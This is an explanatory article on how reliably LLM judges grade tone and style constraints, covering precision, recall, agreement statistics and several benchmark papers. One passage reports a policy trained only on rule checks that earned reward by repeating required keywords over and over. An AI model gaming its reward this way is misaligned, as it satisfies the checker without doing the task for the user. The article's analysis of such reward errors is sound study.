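# How reliably LLM judges reward tone and style instructions, and what their errors do to trained models

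## Soft constraints and the models that judge them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text, and people mostly steer it with written instructions. For example, a user might write, "Write an apology to a customer whose order arrived two weeks late. Keep it under 120 words, in a tone that is professional and warm." This instruction sets a task and two constraints, one on length and one on tone. A short program can check the length by counting words, but somebody has to read the letter to judge its tone.

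Developers need answers to both questions many thousands of times, because they test their models on such instructions and train them on the results. Human readers are too slow and expensive for that, so developers use another language model, an "LLM judge", to answer the question about tone. Its answer becomes a test score or a reward in training. Judges make mistakes, and a model trained on their verdicts learns from those mistakes too.

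### Hard and soft constraints

The word limit is a hard constraint because a program can check it, while the tone is a soft constraint because judging it requires reading the text. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, with length as its example of a hard constraint and style as its example of a soft one. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes valid JSON (a standard data format), a required keyword and a 100-word limit as hard constraints, and a professional and polite tone, a concise answer and a neutral stance as soft ones. A developer can sometimes replace a soft constraint with a hard one that roughly approximates it, such as a 100-word limit in place of a request for concision, but a 90-word letter may still ramble.

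A rule checker is a program that verifies a hard constraint, and it can be very short. Peng and colleagues print one for an 800-word limit that splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the total with 800. With a different number, the same program can check the length of the apology. Someone still has to decide whether the subject line and signature count toward the limit, but after that the checker returns the same result every time.

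Rule checkers do make mistakes in edge cases. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe an instruction to end an email with the words "P.S. I do like the cake". A model complied but put the sentence in bold, and a simple text comparison would have failed it because of the formatting marks. They therefore added a second, looser score, which removes such marks, or the first or last line, before checking. They warn that this score passes some responses that break the rule, for instance when a text exceeds its word limit only because of the deleted line.

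Tone has no such procedure to repair. "Your order was delayed by the carrier. A refund has been issued in line with our policy" is professional but cold. "Oh no, we are SO sorry!! Hugs from the whole team" is warm but unprofessional. Most readers would agree that both fail an instruction to be warm and professional, and would agree about why. But sensible people would disagree about many letters between these two, and the instruction gives them no way to settle it. Zhou and colleagues, at Google, left such requests out of their benchmark for this reason, writing that for an instruction like "write with a funny tone", "the underlying standard is greatly unclear".

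### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to decide whether or how well a response meets a requirement. It usually receives the original instruction, the response, and one or more constraints to check. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) print the full prompt they used in training. It has slots for the input, the generated text and a single criterion, and the judge must answer only YES or NO. For the apology, the criterion would be "the tone is professional and warm".

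Under that prompt's strict rules, the judge must answer NO if the text has even a minor lapse or offers no basis for deciding. The prompt's example is a criterion that every sentence use the second person, which a single stray sentence violates. This works well for features that can be checked sentence by sentence. It is less clear what would count as a minor lapse in warmth, or whether one stiff sentence should fail an otherwise kind letter, and the prompt leaves these questions to the judge.

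Zhang, Yao and colleagues use pointwise judging, in which each constraint gets its own call. Batch judging is cheaper because one call covers all the constraints of an instruction. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a version of it with GPT-4 in *FollowBench*. They showed the judge successive versions of the instruction, each adding one constraint, and told it to identify each addition and end with a list of YES or NO answers, one for each constraint.

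A judge can also return a score or a preference. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score how well responses answered a prompt with its constraints removed. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Most work on constraints uses the binary verdict, which converts directly into a reward of 1 or 0 and can be compared with a human rater's yes or no.

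A "reward model" is anything that turns a response into a training reward, so a judge used in training is one. The term often refers more narrowly to an older type, the preference reward model. To build one, developers collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses, and train a model to give the preferred response the higher score. They don't specify which qualities it should look for, and in use it gets no separate list of constraints, so a graceful apology of 150 words might score well despite the limit. The scores also have no fixed meaning. When Pyatkin and colleagues needed a cut-off between good and poor responses, they chose 7 because that was roughly their reward model's average score.

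They wanted such a model because constraint checks measure so little of a response. One of their prompts was a question about what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, with requirements for certain keywords, a minimum length and some highlighted passages. The model they had trained on rule checks alone repeated the keywords over and over. To fix this, they adjusted the reward of any response that had earned something from the checker, adding 1 if the preference reward model scored it above 7 and subtracting 0.5 otherwise.

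### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning uses these verdicts to change a model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make the better-rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. Peng and colleagues drew sixteen responses per prompt, and Zeng and colleagues drew eight. Both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt.

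For the apology prompt, the policy writes sixteen letters and the judge gives each one a score. The policy gets no example of a good letter and no explanation of warmth, so anything it learns about warmth from this prompt comes from the differences between those scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. *K2-Think* (2025), a report on a reasoning system, credits the method with optimising directly for correctness and avoiding much of the complexity and cost of training on human preferences.

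Instruction following fitted this scheme easily as long as the constraints were hard. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) trained its reasoning model with rewards from the rule checker published by Zhou and colleagues. One sample prompt is a request for tips on managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker returns true or false for each requirement, and the reward is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. If the prompt had also included a request for a soothing tone, the reward would have been the same whether or not the response had one.

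### From rule checkers to mixtures

That blind spot is the main reason developers began mixing rules with judges in 2025. Users often ask for a particular tone, persona or audience. Pyatkin and colleagues, who trained only on checkable constraints, call this focus "limiting" because many of the constraints people use in practice have no easily verified answer. They also concede that their own constraints can seem contrived, such as one that requires every nth word to be in French. Peng and colleagues make the same criticism of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 whose developers used rule-based rewards for instruction following. They found that its improvement was limited and considered its neglect of soft constraints a gap worth filling.

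They also ran a small experiment that supported using code to check hard constraints and a language model to check soft ones. The checker saw pairs of responses to the same instruction and had to pick the one that followed it better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, automatically written code was right 60.6% of the time, and QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, was right 31.5% of the time. When the worse response broke only soft constraints, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Using each where it was stronger gave 58.1% overall, against 48.6% for code alone. Language models did especially badly on length and keywords, perhaps because they count poorly.

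Several of those figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because a tie between the two responses counted as a miss. Even so, 48.1% is weak support for the conclusion that advanced LLMs can "reliably" verify soft constraints. The experiment supports the narrower claim that code is poorly suited to judging style and language models to counting words.

In the resulting design, VerIF, code checks all the hard constraints of an instruction and returns 1 if the response meets them all, otherwise 0. QwQ-32B receives all the soft constraints in a single call and likewise returns 1 only if the response meets them all. The reward is the average of the two scores, so for an instruction with both kinds of constraint it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Models trained this way improved on all five instruction-following benchmarks that Peng and colleagues used.

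Zeng and colleagues trained on the same data but used a stricter rule, which gives a response 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. The two rules score the apology letters as follows, assuming the judge reads each letter correctly.

| Letter | Code (length) | Judge (tone) | Average, as in VerIF | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 words, professional and warm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
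| 90 words, cold | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 150 words, professional and warm | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 150 words, cold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe a drawback of each rule. With all-or-nothing rewards, a weak policy may write a whole group of letters without earning a single 1, which leaves it little to learn from. Averages give it more to learn from but don't distinguish between opposite faults, since the short cold letter and the long warm one both get 0.5. Under either rule, if the judge misclassifies the cold 90-word letter as warm, that letter earns a full 1, the same as the letter the customer should have received.

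VerIF judged all soft constraints in a single call to save computation. Each training step produced 512 responses (16 for each of 32 prompts), and even on eight high-end processors the rewards took about three minutes to compute, roughly 80% of the step. The single call also made the judge's task harder than the paper suggests. The training instructions carried 6.2 constraints on average, and Peng and colleagues class 77.7% of all constraints as soft, so one verdict had to cover nearly five soft constraints on average.

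The 77.7% includes constraints on content and format, so it does not measure tone and style alone. The description of the method lists format constraints as hard, but according to the paper, a program cannot easily check some of them, such as a request for a hierarchical layout. In practice, the boundary between hard and soft depends on which constraints somebody has written a program to check.

### The benchmarks

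Five benchmarks recur in this research, and programs alone grade three of them. IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction. IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues, has 300 prompts with 58 new types, meant to expose models that had learned little beyond IFEval's 25. (The pairs in the VerIF experiment came from a different test set, also called IFBench.) Multi-IF, by He, Jin and colleagues (2024), extends IFEval's prompts into 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages.

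The other two benchmarks mix hard and soft constraints. FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, has 820 instructions, built by adding one constraint at a time, up to five. Rules grade the closed-ended instructions and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones. CFBench, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), has 1,000 Chinese instructions drawn from realistic situations, and GPT-4o grades every response against a checklist. Both define style much as in the apology example, with FollowBench listing tone, sentiment, formality and empathy, and CFBench listing tone, formality, audience and authorial style. Style accounts for only 150 of FollowBench's 820 instructions and about a tenth of CFBench's constraints, so a model can score higher on either without getting better at sounding warm.

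Frontier models now score close to the ceiling on IFEval, and newer benchmarks impose more constraints over longer conversations. These benchmarks still split the checking between programs and LLM judges. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), programs check format, while LLM judges decide 7,959 of the 10,003 items that test "semantic" instructions, such as a tone or an audience. Xu and colleagues had three different models judge identical responses and found that replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

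## What reward precision means and how it is measured

Replacing one judge with another changes a model's score, but that alone doesn't tell a developer which judge to trust. To find out, people have to rate some of the same responses. Suppose a model writes 100 apology letters, and human raters decide that 70 of them are professional and warm and 30 are not. An LLM judge then reads the same letters, with these invented results:

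| | Raters: complies | Raters: violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge approves** | 68 correct approvals | 24 false approvals |
| **Judge rejects** | 2 false rejections | 6 caught violations |

In training, the 24 false approvals would earn a reward they don't deserve, and the 2 false rejections would go without one they do. Several measures summarise the table:

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
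| Precision | correct approvals / all approvals | 68/92 = 73.9% |
| Violation recall | caught violations / all violations | 6/30 = 20% |
| False approval rate (F) | false approvals / all violations | 24/30 = 80% |
| Share of compliant responses approved (T) | correct approvals / all compliant responses | 68/70 = 97.1% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts / all verdicts | 74/100 = 74% |

The false approval rate and violation recall always add up to 100%. Precision can look acceptable even when violation recall is very low, as it does here, because most of the letters were good.

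Papers use "recall" in two ways. It usually means T, the share of good items that a system accepts. *OS-Themis* (2026), a paper on rewards for agents that operate phone and computer screens, uses it that way. With one component removed, its reward system had 89.7% precision but only 5.0% recall, so most of what it approved was a real success, but it rejected 95% of the successes. Zeng and colleagues instead report violation recall, which is the recall of bad responses.

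### Why precision depends on the responses

Let q be the compliance rate, the share of all responses that really comply. Of N responses, qN comply, and the judge approves a share T of them, which makes qTN correct approvals. The other (1 − q)N are violations, and the judge approves a share F of those, which makes (1 − q)FN false approvals. Precision is the correct approvals divided by all approvals, and N cancels out:

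precision = qT / (qT + (1 − q)F)

A judge that approves everything has T = 1 and F = 1. The denominator becomes q + (1 − q) = 1, so its precision is q. Such a judge would have 70% precision on the apology letters without reading them. A judge that approves at random also has precision q, because T and F are then equal.

A precision figure therefore means little without the compliance rate. The next table shows the formula's results for two judges that both approve 97% of compliant responses. The lenient judge also approves 79% of violations, while the stricter one approves 36%.

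| Compliance rate | Approve everything | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 96% |

The lenient judge has higher precision when 90% of responses comply than the stricter judge has when 70% do. Precision therefore compares judges fairly only if they grade the same responses. A judge's precision also rises as the policy it trains gets better at following instructions, even if the judge hasn't changed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) encountered this problem in a programming experiment. A small verifier had lower precision than a larger one, but each had graded the outputs of the model it was training, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the two trained models.

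Accuracy has the same weakness, since a judge that approves everything is also right q of the time. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) had people label 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, then tested seven language models as judges, some both with and without reasoning, which made eleven set-ups. People labelled 555 of the constraints satisfied, so a blanket "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three set-ups beat that, and the best reached 85.8%. The other eight caught some violations, while a blanket "yes" catches none, but anyone who picked a judge by accuracy alone would have preferred the blanket "yes" to most of the set-ups.

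*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J instead, a statistic from medical testing that equals T − F. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves everything or guesses, and it doesn't depend on the compliance rate. When a judge compares two models, the measured gap between their compliance rates is the true gap multiplied by J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, also describes a verifier by its two error rates and by J.

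### How Zeng and colleagues measured it

*Precision over Diversity* bases its argument on a fairly small test of 200 instances, 100 with hard constraints from IFEval and 100 with soft constraints from CFBench. Zeng and colleagues collected responses from the model they were going to train, and three experts rated them blind. A senior researcher made the final decision if the experts' verdicts conflicted or their scores were far apart.

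*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, gives more detail on how responses were rated. The raters were graduate-level researchers in language processing who did not know which model had written a response or what reward it had received. They marked hard constraints pass or fail and scored soft constraints from 1 (complete violation) to 5 (perfect alignment), with 4 or more counting as a pass.

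Under that cut-off, a letter that is professional but only somewhat warm might get a 3 and count as a violation, so a judge that approves it makes a false approval. If 3 had counted as a pass, the compliance rate and every judge's precision would have stayed the same or risen, even though the judges' verdicts were unchanged.

The judges worked in batch mode and produced these figures:

| Constraints | Reward model | Precision (%) | Violation recall (%) |
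|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Rule checker | 96.0 | 81.2 |
| Soft | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| Soft | QwQ-32B | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| Soft | Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 20.9 |
| Soft | Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 12.3 |

All four judges did better on soft constraints when they checked one constraint per call, but VerIF used batch judging in training, with QwQ-32B as the judge. In this test, QwQ-32B caught a third of the violations. Qwen3-32B, which Zeng and colleagues used for their training runs, caught about a fifth.

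The rule checker's violation recall is also a little surprising. The paper describes such checkers as "a near-perfect ground truth", yet this one passed nearly a fifth of the responses that the experts marked as failing. Perhaps the experts occasionally miscounted, or applied some instructions more broadly than the checker did.

### How much better than approving everything?

Zeng and colleagues don't compare their judges with blanket approval, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The precision formula can be rearranged as

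precision / (1 − precision) = q / (1 − q) × T / F

For Qwen3-32B, F is 1 − 0.209 = 0.791. The paper doesn't report T, but a judge that approves so many violations presumably rejects few good responses, so this estimate assumes T is 0.97. The left side of the equation is 0.745 / 0.255, or 2.92, and T / F is 1.23. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.38 for q / (1 − q), which makes q about 70%.

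On this estimate, a judge that approved every response would have had a precision of about 70%, and Qwen3-32B's precision was about 4 points higher. Out of every 100 responses, Qwen3-32B would have rejected about eight, six of them correctly. The invented judge of the apology letters had nearly the same results.

The same calculation gives an advantage of about 2 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 7 for QwQ-32B and 16 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The implied compliance rate is between 69.7% and 71.2% for all four judges. These rates should agree if the judges scored the same responses, so the result is mildly reassuring about the method, although the rates would also agree if all four judges shared some other value of T.

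*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think T is lower than 0.97. It tested four large open models as judges, and they approved only 85% to 91% of compliant answers. If Qwen3-32B approved 85% of compliant answers (T = 0.85), its advantage over blanket approval would shrink to 1.4 points. If it approved all of them, the advantage would be 4.7 points. The advantage is therefore small whatever T is, provided "precision" has its usual meaning.

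In the same test, the judges caught more than 98% of violations. This is compatible with the 21% for Qwen3-32B because the task was much easier. Each answer had one constraint, Canaverde and colleagues had filtered out constraints on which judges often disagreed, and the violations came from models instructed to commit them. It is easier to spot a letter written to be cold than one whose writer tried to be warm and fell short. Failed attempts are probably more common than deliberate violations in training, where the policy is supposed to follow the instruction.

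With T again at 0.97, Youden's J is 0.18 for Qwen3-32B and 0.61 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. If one model's true compliance rate were 10 percentage points higher than another's, the measured gap would be about 1.8 points with Qwen3-32B as the judge and about 6 points with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

### Precision or agreement?

"Precision" may not have its normal meaning here. Zeng and colleagues give no formula, and they describe the rule checker's score of 96.0 as a "96% agreement rate with human judgments". An agreement rate usually means accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the raters'.

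The soft-constraint figures could be either precisions or accuracies. Accuracy equals qT + (1 − q)(1 − F), and if the reported numbers are accuracies, the same assumption about T gives compliance rates from 67.8% to 70.6%. For Qwen3-32B, the two readings give compliance rates within a tenth of a point of each other. When a judge approves nearly everything and about 70% of responses comply, precision and accuracy are almost equal, as they were for the apology letters (73.9% and 74%).

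The hard constraints are more informative. If the rule checker's 96.0 is precision in the standard sense, its violation recall of 81.2% implies that at least 82% of the verdicts were on compliant responses. A judge that approved everything would then have had a precision of at least 82%. Three of the four LLM judges scored between 71.5% and 80.7% on hard constraints, so they would have done worse than that, which can only happen if a judge approves violations at a higher rate than compliant responses. Qwen3-32B, with 76.5% precision and 30.6% violation recall, would have approved 69% of the violations but at most about half of the compliant responses, which is hard to explain.

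If the figures are accuracies, Qwen3-32B approved up to about 89% of the compliant responses to hard constraints, much like the judges that Canaverde and colleagues tested. Accuracy therefore seems the better reading for the hard constraints, assuming that the checker and the judges graded the same items. If the figures for soft constraints are also accuracies, Qwen3-32B may have no advantage. With T at 0.90, its figures would imply that about 78% of responses complied, so approving every response would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the judge.

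*TinyJudge* reports the same precision figures as *Precision over Diversity*, identical to the decimal in all 17 cases, but omits violation recall, which had the more alarming results. It also gives the source of the hard items as CFBench instead of IFEval. Different items would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. The two papers also report different levels of agreement among the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). Kappa is 0.72 for soft constraints and 0.89 for hard constraints in *TinyJudge*, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 in *Precision over Diversity*.

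According to *TinyJudge*, the items came from a "Hard-Only subset" and a "Soft-Only subset" of CFBench. Zhang and colleagues published CFBench with an Easy Set and a Hard Set, split by difficulty, and its instructions average 4.24 constraints of 3.2 different types. Someone must therefore have selected or separated the soft constraints, but neither description of the labelling explains how.

*TinyJudge* uses "reward precision" in yet another sense. The paper proposes small specialised judges, trained on verdicts from Gemini-3.0-Pro, and its headline result is a 12% improvement in reward precision. The labels for that comparison also came from Gemini-3.0-Pro, averaged over five evaluations, rather than from people, so the figure measures how well the small judges agree with the model whose verdicts they were trained on. If Gemini-3.0-Pro is too lenient about tone, a small judge that copies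 its leniency will score higher than one that agrees with human raters.

The 12% gain is also for the largest version. Three judges with 4 billion parameters each scored 0.913, against 0.795 for Qwen3-32B. The 0.6-billion-parameter judges that the abstract emphasises scored 0.852, a gain of about 6 points. This comparison can't show whether the small judges are also better than Qwen3-32B by human standards, though they may well be.

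### Sampling error and the number of labels

With 100 verdicts on soft constraints, a precision of 74.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Violation recall is less certain because it is calculated only from the violations. If there were 30 violations, a recall of 20.9% would have a margin of about 15 points. The 43-point gap in violation recall between Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B is too large to be due to chance, but the estimated 4-point advantage over approving every response would be based on only eight rejections.

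The actual number of verdicts was probably larger. A violation recall of 33.1% requires at least 118 violations (39/118 is the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to it), but there were only 100 soft instances. Unless the figure is an average over several runs, the count must have covered individual constraints or several responses per instruction. Individual constraints seem more likely, since 100 CFBench instructions would contain about 420 constraints, and 30% of those is about 125 violations. The model also satisfied every constraint in only 44% of CFBench instructions, well below the 70% compliance rate that the figures imply, which fits a count of individual constraints.

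About 420 verdicts would roughly halve the margins, to 4 points for precision and 7 for violation recall, if the verdicts were independent. But several verdicts concern the same response, and a judge that misreads a letter's tone may get two or three constraints wrong at once. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It audited 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed a stricter check, and found that 47.6% were wrong. The rest had failed the check for other reasons, such as a faulty test. Treating the programs as independent would give the 47.6% figure a margin of about 2 points, but allowing for clustering by task gave an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%.

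If the figures do count single constraints, they also overstate how reliable Zeng and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward is. Suppose a response has five soft constraints, and each approval is correct 74.5% of the time, independently of the others. A response approved on all five would then actually satisfy all five only 23% of the time. Violations tend to occur together, so the true share is probably higher, but it would still be well below 74.5%.

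A developer who knows T and F can correct a judge's scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from the 1970s for this:

compliance rate = (judge's approval rate − F) / (T − F)

On the estimates above, Qwen3-32B approved 91.7% of responses, which the formula converts to a compliance rate of 70.4%. However, T and F must come from human labels, and the formula divides any error in them by J, which is T − F. When the judge is weak, J is small, so a small error in F causes a large error in the estimated compliance rate.

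Their variance formula gives the number of human labels needed to estimate the compliance rate with a judge. Suppose a developer wants the estimate to be within 5 points either way, can run the judge on unlimited responses, and splits the human labels evenly between compliant responses and violations. The developer would need about 2,800 labels with a judge like Qwen3-32B and about 290 with one like Gemini-2.5-Pro. Without a judge, people would need to rate a random sample of about 320 responses, so Qwen3-32B in batch mode is worse than no judge for this purpose.

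*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting T, violation recall and J, with confidence intervals, alongside any results from a judge. It adds that error rates measured on one model's responses may not hold for another's. The error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured may likewise not hold during training, because they come from the untrained model's responses and the policy's writing changes as it learns from the judge.

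## How far judges and human raters disagree on tone and style

Zeng and colleagues tested four LLM judges on 100 soft-constraint instances. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative measurement so far because it compared 22 judges with human raters on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses.

The instructions come from existing benchmarks, real chat users and an LLM that wrote additional ones. Some are single requests, some are part of longer conversations, and some come with a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instruction to the model. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average. Sixteen models wrote the responses, but all the responses to a given instruction came from the same model, as in training.

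Two raters judged each response separately, and a third person settled their disagreements and checked about a third of the other responses. Programs labelled the constraints that already had a checking script. In the first round, the two raters agreed 92% of the time. According to the final labels, the responses satisfied 74.6% of their constraints. A new team then repeated the labelling to measure how well people do the judges' task.

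### Catching violations

Wen and colleagues report two F1 scores for each judge. The F1 score for violations rewards a judge for catching violations and penalises it for rejecting good responses:

F1 = 2 × caught violations / (2 × caught violations + missed violations + false rejections)

The invented judge of the apology letters caught 6 violations, missed 24 and wrongly rejected 2 good letters, so its F1 for violations is 12/38, or 0.32. Its F1 for compliance is 136/162, or 0.84, using the same formula with correct approvals in place of caught violations. A judge that approves nearly everything typically has this kind of gap between the two scores.

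| Judge | F1, compliance | F1, violations | Violations caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human team | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 37% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 36% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% |

A judge that approved everything would get a respectable compliance score, about the same as that of Qwen-3-32B, the lowest-scoring judge. With 74.6% compliance, its F1 would be 149.2/174.6, or 0.855, against 0.853 for Qwen-3-32B. This comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen-3-32B because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each instruction and then average. Compliance varies between instructions, so approving everything would probably average a little below 0.855.

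The last column is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. The compliance rate and the two F1 scores determine how many violations a judge caught, if we treat the averages as if they came from a single count. By the same calculation, every judge in the table approved 92% to 96% of the compliant responses, so the judges differ mainly in how many violations they caught.

The estimates are close to Zeng and colleagues' figures for the two judges that appear in both tests: 24% against 21% for Qwen-3-32B, and 36% against 33% for QwQ-32B. Different people labelled different responses in the two tests, so the low figures are unlikely to be an accident of one small sample. Wen and colleagues also told the judges to be as strict as possible and to approve a response only if it met every part of the constraint, so a lax prompt doesn't explain the figures either.

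The fresh human team also missed about a third of the violations in the final labels, so some of those violations must have been debatable. The right standard for a judge is therefore the human score of 0.744. Gemini-3-Pro came fairly close to that score, but the 32-billion-parameter models that researchers have used as training rewards did not.

### Ranking responses to the same instruction

Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, a judge that overrates them all equally does little harm. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges put responses in the right order. They counted one response as better than another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. For example, if the prompt asks for a short, warm apology, a short, warm response ranks above a short, cold one. A short, cold response can't be ranked against a long, warm one,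 because each breaks a different constraint.

Each judge scored a response by the share of the response's constraints that the judge considered met. Wen and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the human one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order, 0 when there are as many right pairs as wrong ones, and −1 when every pair is reversed. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.609, Qwen-3-32B 0.285 and the fresh human team 0.755. If no two responses had tied, those figures would mean that Gemini-3-Pro ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, Qwen-3-32B 64% and the human team 88%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

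These were also the clearer pairs, because reviewers kept only 71.2% of the candidates. They dropped, for example, pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. A judge used in training has to score such pairs too, so it probably ranks responses less accurately there.

Dedicated reward models, which developers train specifically to score responses, all had correlations below 0.2, compared with 0.285 for Qwen-3-32B. But the reward models had a harder task, because they had to find the constraints in the instruction themselves, while the general models worked through a checklist. When Qwen-3-32B compared whole responses without a checklist, its correlation fell to 0.129, slightly below the best reward model's 0.133. The checklist therefore seems to matter more than the type of model, although Gemini-3-Flash reached 0.513 without one.

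Part of the drop came from a group of instructions in which the system prompt and the user contradicted each other. The raters prioritized the system prompt, but most judges preferred responses that obeyed the user. Of the 16 judges that Wen and colleagues list for this group, 14 scored below zero.

Poor ranking does less harm than one might expect when a judge only has to choose the best response. On 300 new instructions with eight responses each, the responses that Gemini-3-Flash chose satisfied 85.1% of their constraints, compared with 81.1% for those that Qwen-3-32B chose. In training, however, the judge's errors affect thousands of updates instead of a single choice.

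### Style compared with format

All these results combine tone with word limits and JSON formatting. To separate them, Wen and colleagues sorted the constraints into seven categories and calculated a Matthews correlation coefficient for each, which is the ordinary correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the human ones. As with Youden's J, a judge gains nothing on it by approving everything.

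Judges generally did best on numerical and format constraints. They struggled with "style", which covers genre, emotion, tone and narrative perspective, and with "situation", which covers playing a persona or writing within a scenario. The gap between judges and the fresh human team was also widest in these two categories. Wen and colleagues chart the results without printing the values, so the size of the gap on style is uncertain.

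They suggest that these constraints require an understanding of social context and that a yes-or-no verdict may suit them badly. This plausibly explains only part of the gap. If style were hard only because people disagree about it, the fresh human team should have dropped about as far as the judges did, but it dropped less. Judges apparently miss some things that people notice and agree on. However, the two human teams shared written guidelines and training, which may have made them agree more than ordinary customers would.

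The category also covers narrative perspective, such as whether a story uses the first person. That is much easier to check than warmth, so a score for tone alone might be even lower.

Judges also did worse when an instruction had more constraints and when a stronger model had written the responses. Better responses have fewer and subtler faults, so a policy may become harder to judge as it improves in training, even though the judge's precision rises with the compliance rate.

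### Smaller studies

Several smaller studies report both how well a judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check eight constraints on business writing, such as keeping to a given tone and avoiding contradictions, and had two experts rate 250 of the responses. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 100 short stories. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether each of 90 responses showed a specified fault. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) covered judgments of which of two dialogue systems would satisfy a user more, on criteria that included tone. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5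 and three people score 54 messages to an employer.

| Study | What was judged | Measure | Judge and humans | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpura and colleagues | Eight constraints, including tone | Agreement | 0.82 and 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | Stories, all labels | Agreement | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | Stories, tone only | Agreement | 81.7% | 84.6% |
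| *EUDAIMONIA* | Presence of a fault | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | User satisfaction | Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Quality of a message | Rank correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Judges look nearly as good as people in some rows and close to useless in others. Much of that spread comes from differences in the measure used and the material judged.

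### Why the figures differ so much

Percentage agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In the apology example, the judge and the raters gave the same verdict on 74% of the letters. The judge approved 92% of the letters and the raters approved 70%, so by chance alone they would both approve 64.4% and both reject 2.4%, which makes 66.8% in all. Kappa is the part of the remaining 33.2 points that the judge achieved:

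kappa = (74 − 66.8) / (100 − 66.8) = 0.22

The same 100 verdicts therefore give an F1 of 0.84 for compliance, agreement of 0.74, an F1 of 0.32 for violations and a kappa of 0.22, and whoever reports the result can choose which of these to use.

Percent agreement and kappa can rank two results in opposite orders. The first-round raters of Wen and colleagues agreed 92% of the time with a kappa of 0.67, while pairs of raters in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed 88.9% of the time with a kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was more likely in the study by Wen and colleagues.

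Measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. Annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while the two judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Excluding ties raises average agreement between judges and people from 59.0% to 76.3%.

A third difference is what the judge is compared with. Some studies compare individual raters with each other but compare the judge with the raters' combined verdict, which favours the judge. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two raters will agree 82% of the time. The majority of the three is right 97% of the time, so the judge will agree with it 88% of the time. The judge seems better than a human rater, although they are equally accurate.

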